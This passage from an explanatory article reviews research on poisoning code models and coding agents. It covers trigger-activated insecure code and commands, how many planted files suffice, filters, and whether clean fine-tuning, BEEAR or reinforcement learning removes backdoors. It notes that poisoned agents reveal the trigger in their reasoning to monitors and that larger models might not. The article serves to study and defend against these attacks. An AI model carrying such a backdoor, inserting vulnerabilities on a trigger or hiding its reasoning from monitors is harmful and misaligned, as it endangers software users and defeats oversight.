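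The attack was less reliable outside Claude Code, the agent software that the planted records came from. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell from 97.0% in Claude Code to 74.0% in Pi, an open-source alternative, and to 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex, which uses a different format for commands. With the 9-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 91.0% in Claude Code to 77.0% in Pi and 63.0% in Codex.

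The poisoned agents also mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before running the command, as the planted records had trained them to do. When the records lacked these mentions, the success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. For models of this size, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would therefore have a clear sign to look for. Syros and colleagues suggest that larger models might learn the behaviour without such mentions in the records.

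### How many planted examples are enough?

Because modern training sets are so large, it matters a lot whether an attack needs a fixed number of planted files or a fixed share of the dataset. If planted files had to make up 0.2% of the 3.98 billion files that Tu and colleagues kept, an attacker would need about 8 million of them. If a few hundred were enough for a dataset of any size, one person could supply them.

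The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents is still Souly and colleagues' tests of general language models, in which 250 were enough. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* also argues that the number matters rather than the share, and cites a 2025 study of code models in which about 20 planted examples out of 450,000 (roughly 0.004%) created a working backdoor. But the number needed may differ from one behaviour to another.

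The agent experiments needed more planted records. Syros and colleagues added roughly 600 or 1,200 of them to about 2,400 clean records, equal to 25% or 50% of the clean set. With the smaller amount, success rates were at least 85.9% on familiar tasks but only 32.7% to 63.4% in unfamiliar projects. Several hundred examples were therefore enough to teach the behaviour, but not to make it carry over reliably to new projects. Because the number and share of planted records rose together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

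One result from Tran and colleagues seems to contradict the idea of a fixed number of poisoned examples. When they mixed their poisoned dataset with about 100,000 clean scripts and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on both at once, the attack failed. For input validation, the mixture contained almost 10,000 poisoned examples, or about 8% of the total, yet the model wrote insecure code for only 3.3% of the prompts with the trigger. When they trained the model on the clean scripts first and the poisoned dataset second, the rate was 97.6%.

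This would be good news for developers, because an attacker who only plants files in public repositories can't choose the order of training. Tran and colleagues attribute the failure to the imbalance between clean and poisoned examples. However, the published rates for the mixed model are suspiciously close to those of the original, matching to within rounding in 22 of 24 comparisons. Training on 120,000 scripts should have changed the model's suggestions at least a little, even if the poison had no effect. The training run may not have worked, and someone should repeat it before developers rely on dilution.

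### What would a modern pipeline let in?

Pretraining is still the easiest stage of training for an attacker to poison. Model developers collect huge amounts of public code, and ordinary-looking files with a few insecure lines could pass the usual checks for popularity, duplicates and quality.

Scanning this data for known flaws is feasible. Tran and colleagues ran CodeQL on 6 million scripts from The Stack, a large public collection of source code. They found too few scripts with command-injection flaws to fine-tune a model on, so discarding every file flagged for that flaw would remove very little of a developer's training data. The scan would still miss the insecure code that COVERT hides in docstrings and most of the code that CodeBreaker disguises.

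Tran and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the insecure scripts found in the same scan, which were written by ordinary programmers, not planted by an attacker. The model's rate of insecure code rose from 3.4% to 38.2% for input validation and from 3.5% to 14.2% for path traversal, but only from 0.5% to 2.3% for cross-site scripting. The researchers blame the weak results on the low quality and variety of the scripts. A good filter would therefore be worthwhile for a developer even without an attacker, though its benefit would vary between flaws.

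Later stages of training are less vulnerable to the attacks on code suggestion. Syros and colleagues explain that when developers fine-tune an agent on records of its work, they normally calculate the loss only on what the agent wrote. The model still sees the user's instructions, the files the agent opened and the results of its commands, but it doesn't learn to predict them. A docstring poisoned by COVERT would therefore have little direct effect if it appeared only in a file the agent read. It could still have an effect in the first stage, where models usually train on whole files.

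This protection depends on the agent's own output being clean. Syros and colleagues collected their clean records from a larger, 122-billion-parameter model and kept only correctly solved tasks. Tests of whether a program works often don't check whether it is secure, so such a filter could keep working but vulnerable solutions. If the larger model had a backdoor, some of its insecure solutions might end up in the smaller model's training data.

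None of these filters helps a developer who downloads a poisoned checkpoint, because the attacker poisoned the model on their own computer. Both the formatting attack and Kerkoporta work this way. They are good evidence that recent models can learn planted behaviour, but weak evidence that an attacker could get poisoned data past a careful company's filters.

### Later training often leaves the backdoor in place

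Tran and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a poisoned model on clean code weakens the backdoor, using the 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 secure scripts. They also tried BEEAR, a defence that uses adversarial training to steer a model towards safe behaviour. The table gives the share of suggestions that were insecure when the trigger was present.

| Flaw | Before | After fine-tuning on secure scripts | After BEEAR |
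|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Path traversal | 85.8% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Command injection | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| SQL injection | 72.4% | 60.2% | 57.8% |

The secure scripts did not include the trigger, so they mostly reinforced what the model already did without it. In another test, Tran and colleagues put the scripts into five common formats, with about 1,500 in the trigger format. The attack's success rate for input validation fell from 97.6% to 88.6%, but the rate of insecure code without the trigger rose from 2.8% to 20.5%. The extra training weakened the link between the trigger and the flaw more than it removed the flaw, so it could have put more users at risk.

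Telling the 32-billion-parameter model to write secure code also made almost no difference, as none of its rates changed by more than half a percentage point.

Modern agents also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Syros and colleagues briefly trained their poisoned agents this way on ordinary programming tasks. They measured the agents' normal ability on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports, and TerminalBench-Lite, which uses command-line tasks.

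| Model and stage | Attack success | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | – | 42.9% | 31.0% |
| 4 billion, after poisoning | 94.8% | 38.1% | 24.1% |
| 4 billion, after 12 further steps | 96.2% | 40.9% | 35.6% |
| 9 billion, original | – | 54.3% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion, after poisoning | 84.1% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| 9 billion, after 22 further steps | 83.8% | 47.3% | 36.5% |

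The backdoor survived the extra training almost unchanged. Syros and colleagues conclude that training which reinforces good behaviour is not an effective defence, but their experiment is too limited to show this in general. The attacker ran the extra training to restore the model's ability, not to remove the backdoor, and used only 100 to 200 tasks, whereas a large company would train for far longer. If the trigger never appeared in the attacker's tasks, the model was also never penalised for responding to it.

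The paper also argues that victims have a reason to adopt the poisoned models because they sometimes outperform the originals. The smaller model did outperform its original on TerminalBench-Lite, but the original had received no reinforcement learning, which might have improved it as much or more. The larger model remained well below its original on both tests, unless you exclude the runs that exceeded the time limit.

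Earlier work on larger-scale safety training suggests the same conclusion. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites experiments by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. According to AISLE, one of the models in those experiments wrote secure code when the prompt stated one year and insecure code when it stated another.

Clean training had more effect in two studies that used less poison, Souly and colleagues' study and the fine-pruning test on CodeGen models. Backdoors that an attacker builds with full control of the training, using thousands of examples, may be harder to remove than those from a few planted files. If so, ordinary data poisoning would survive less well than the recent results suggest. A direct test would plant a few hundred files in the first stage and then put the model through a full modern training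 process.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The researchers planted the data themselves in all the experiments on SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle, CodeBreaker, the formatting attack and Kerkoporta. Their results show what an attacker could do, but they include no confirmed case of a criminal or a government hiding insecure code in training data to change a model's suggestions.

Criminals have also attacked AI tools with ordinary malicious software, which works without changing what any model has learned. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that researchers have found, on public sharing sites, malicious model files that run code as soon as someone loads them. Safer file formats and scanners can stop this kind of attack, but they don't check how the model behaves afterwards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that in November 2026, two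 releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, contained a program that stole login credentials.

An attacker can also create a backdoor without using training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could give an agent a hidden harmful behaviour, and reports that leading AI agents can find the unusual edits. A Korean news report on the technique, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026), adds that Claude Code found most of the edits and that no real misuse had been observed.

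A malicious package is a quicker and more predictable way to compromise a programmer's computer than poisoned training data. The attacker chooses exactly what the package does, and it works as soon as someone installs it. An attacker who plants insecure code has to wait for a company to collect it and train a model, then hope that a programmer accepts the model's suggestion and releases it in software the attacker can find.

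The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would look like a model making a common security mistake, and the planted files would look like the work of careless programmers. Even an investigator who traced an insecure suggestion to particular files would need further evidence, such as a group of linked accounts publishing the same flaw, to show that the flaw was deliberate.
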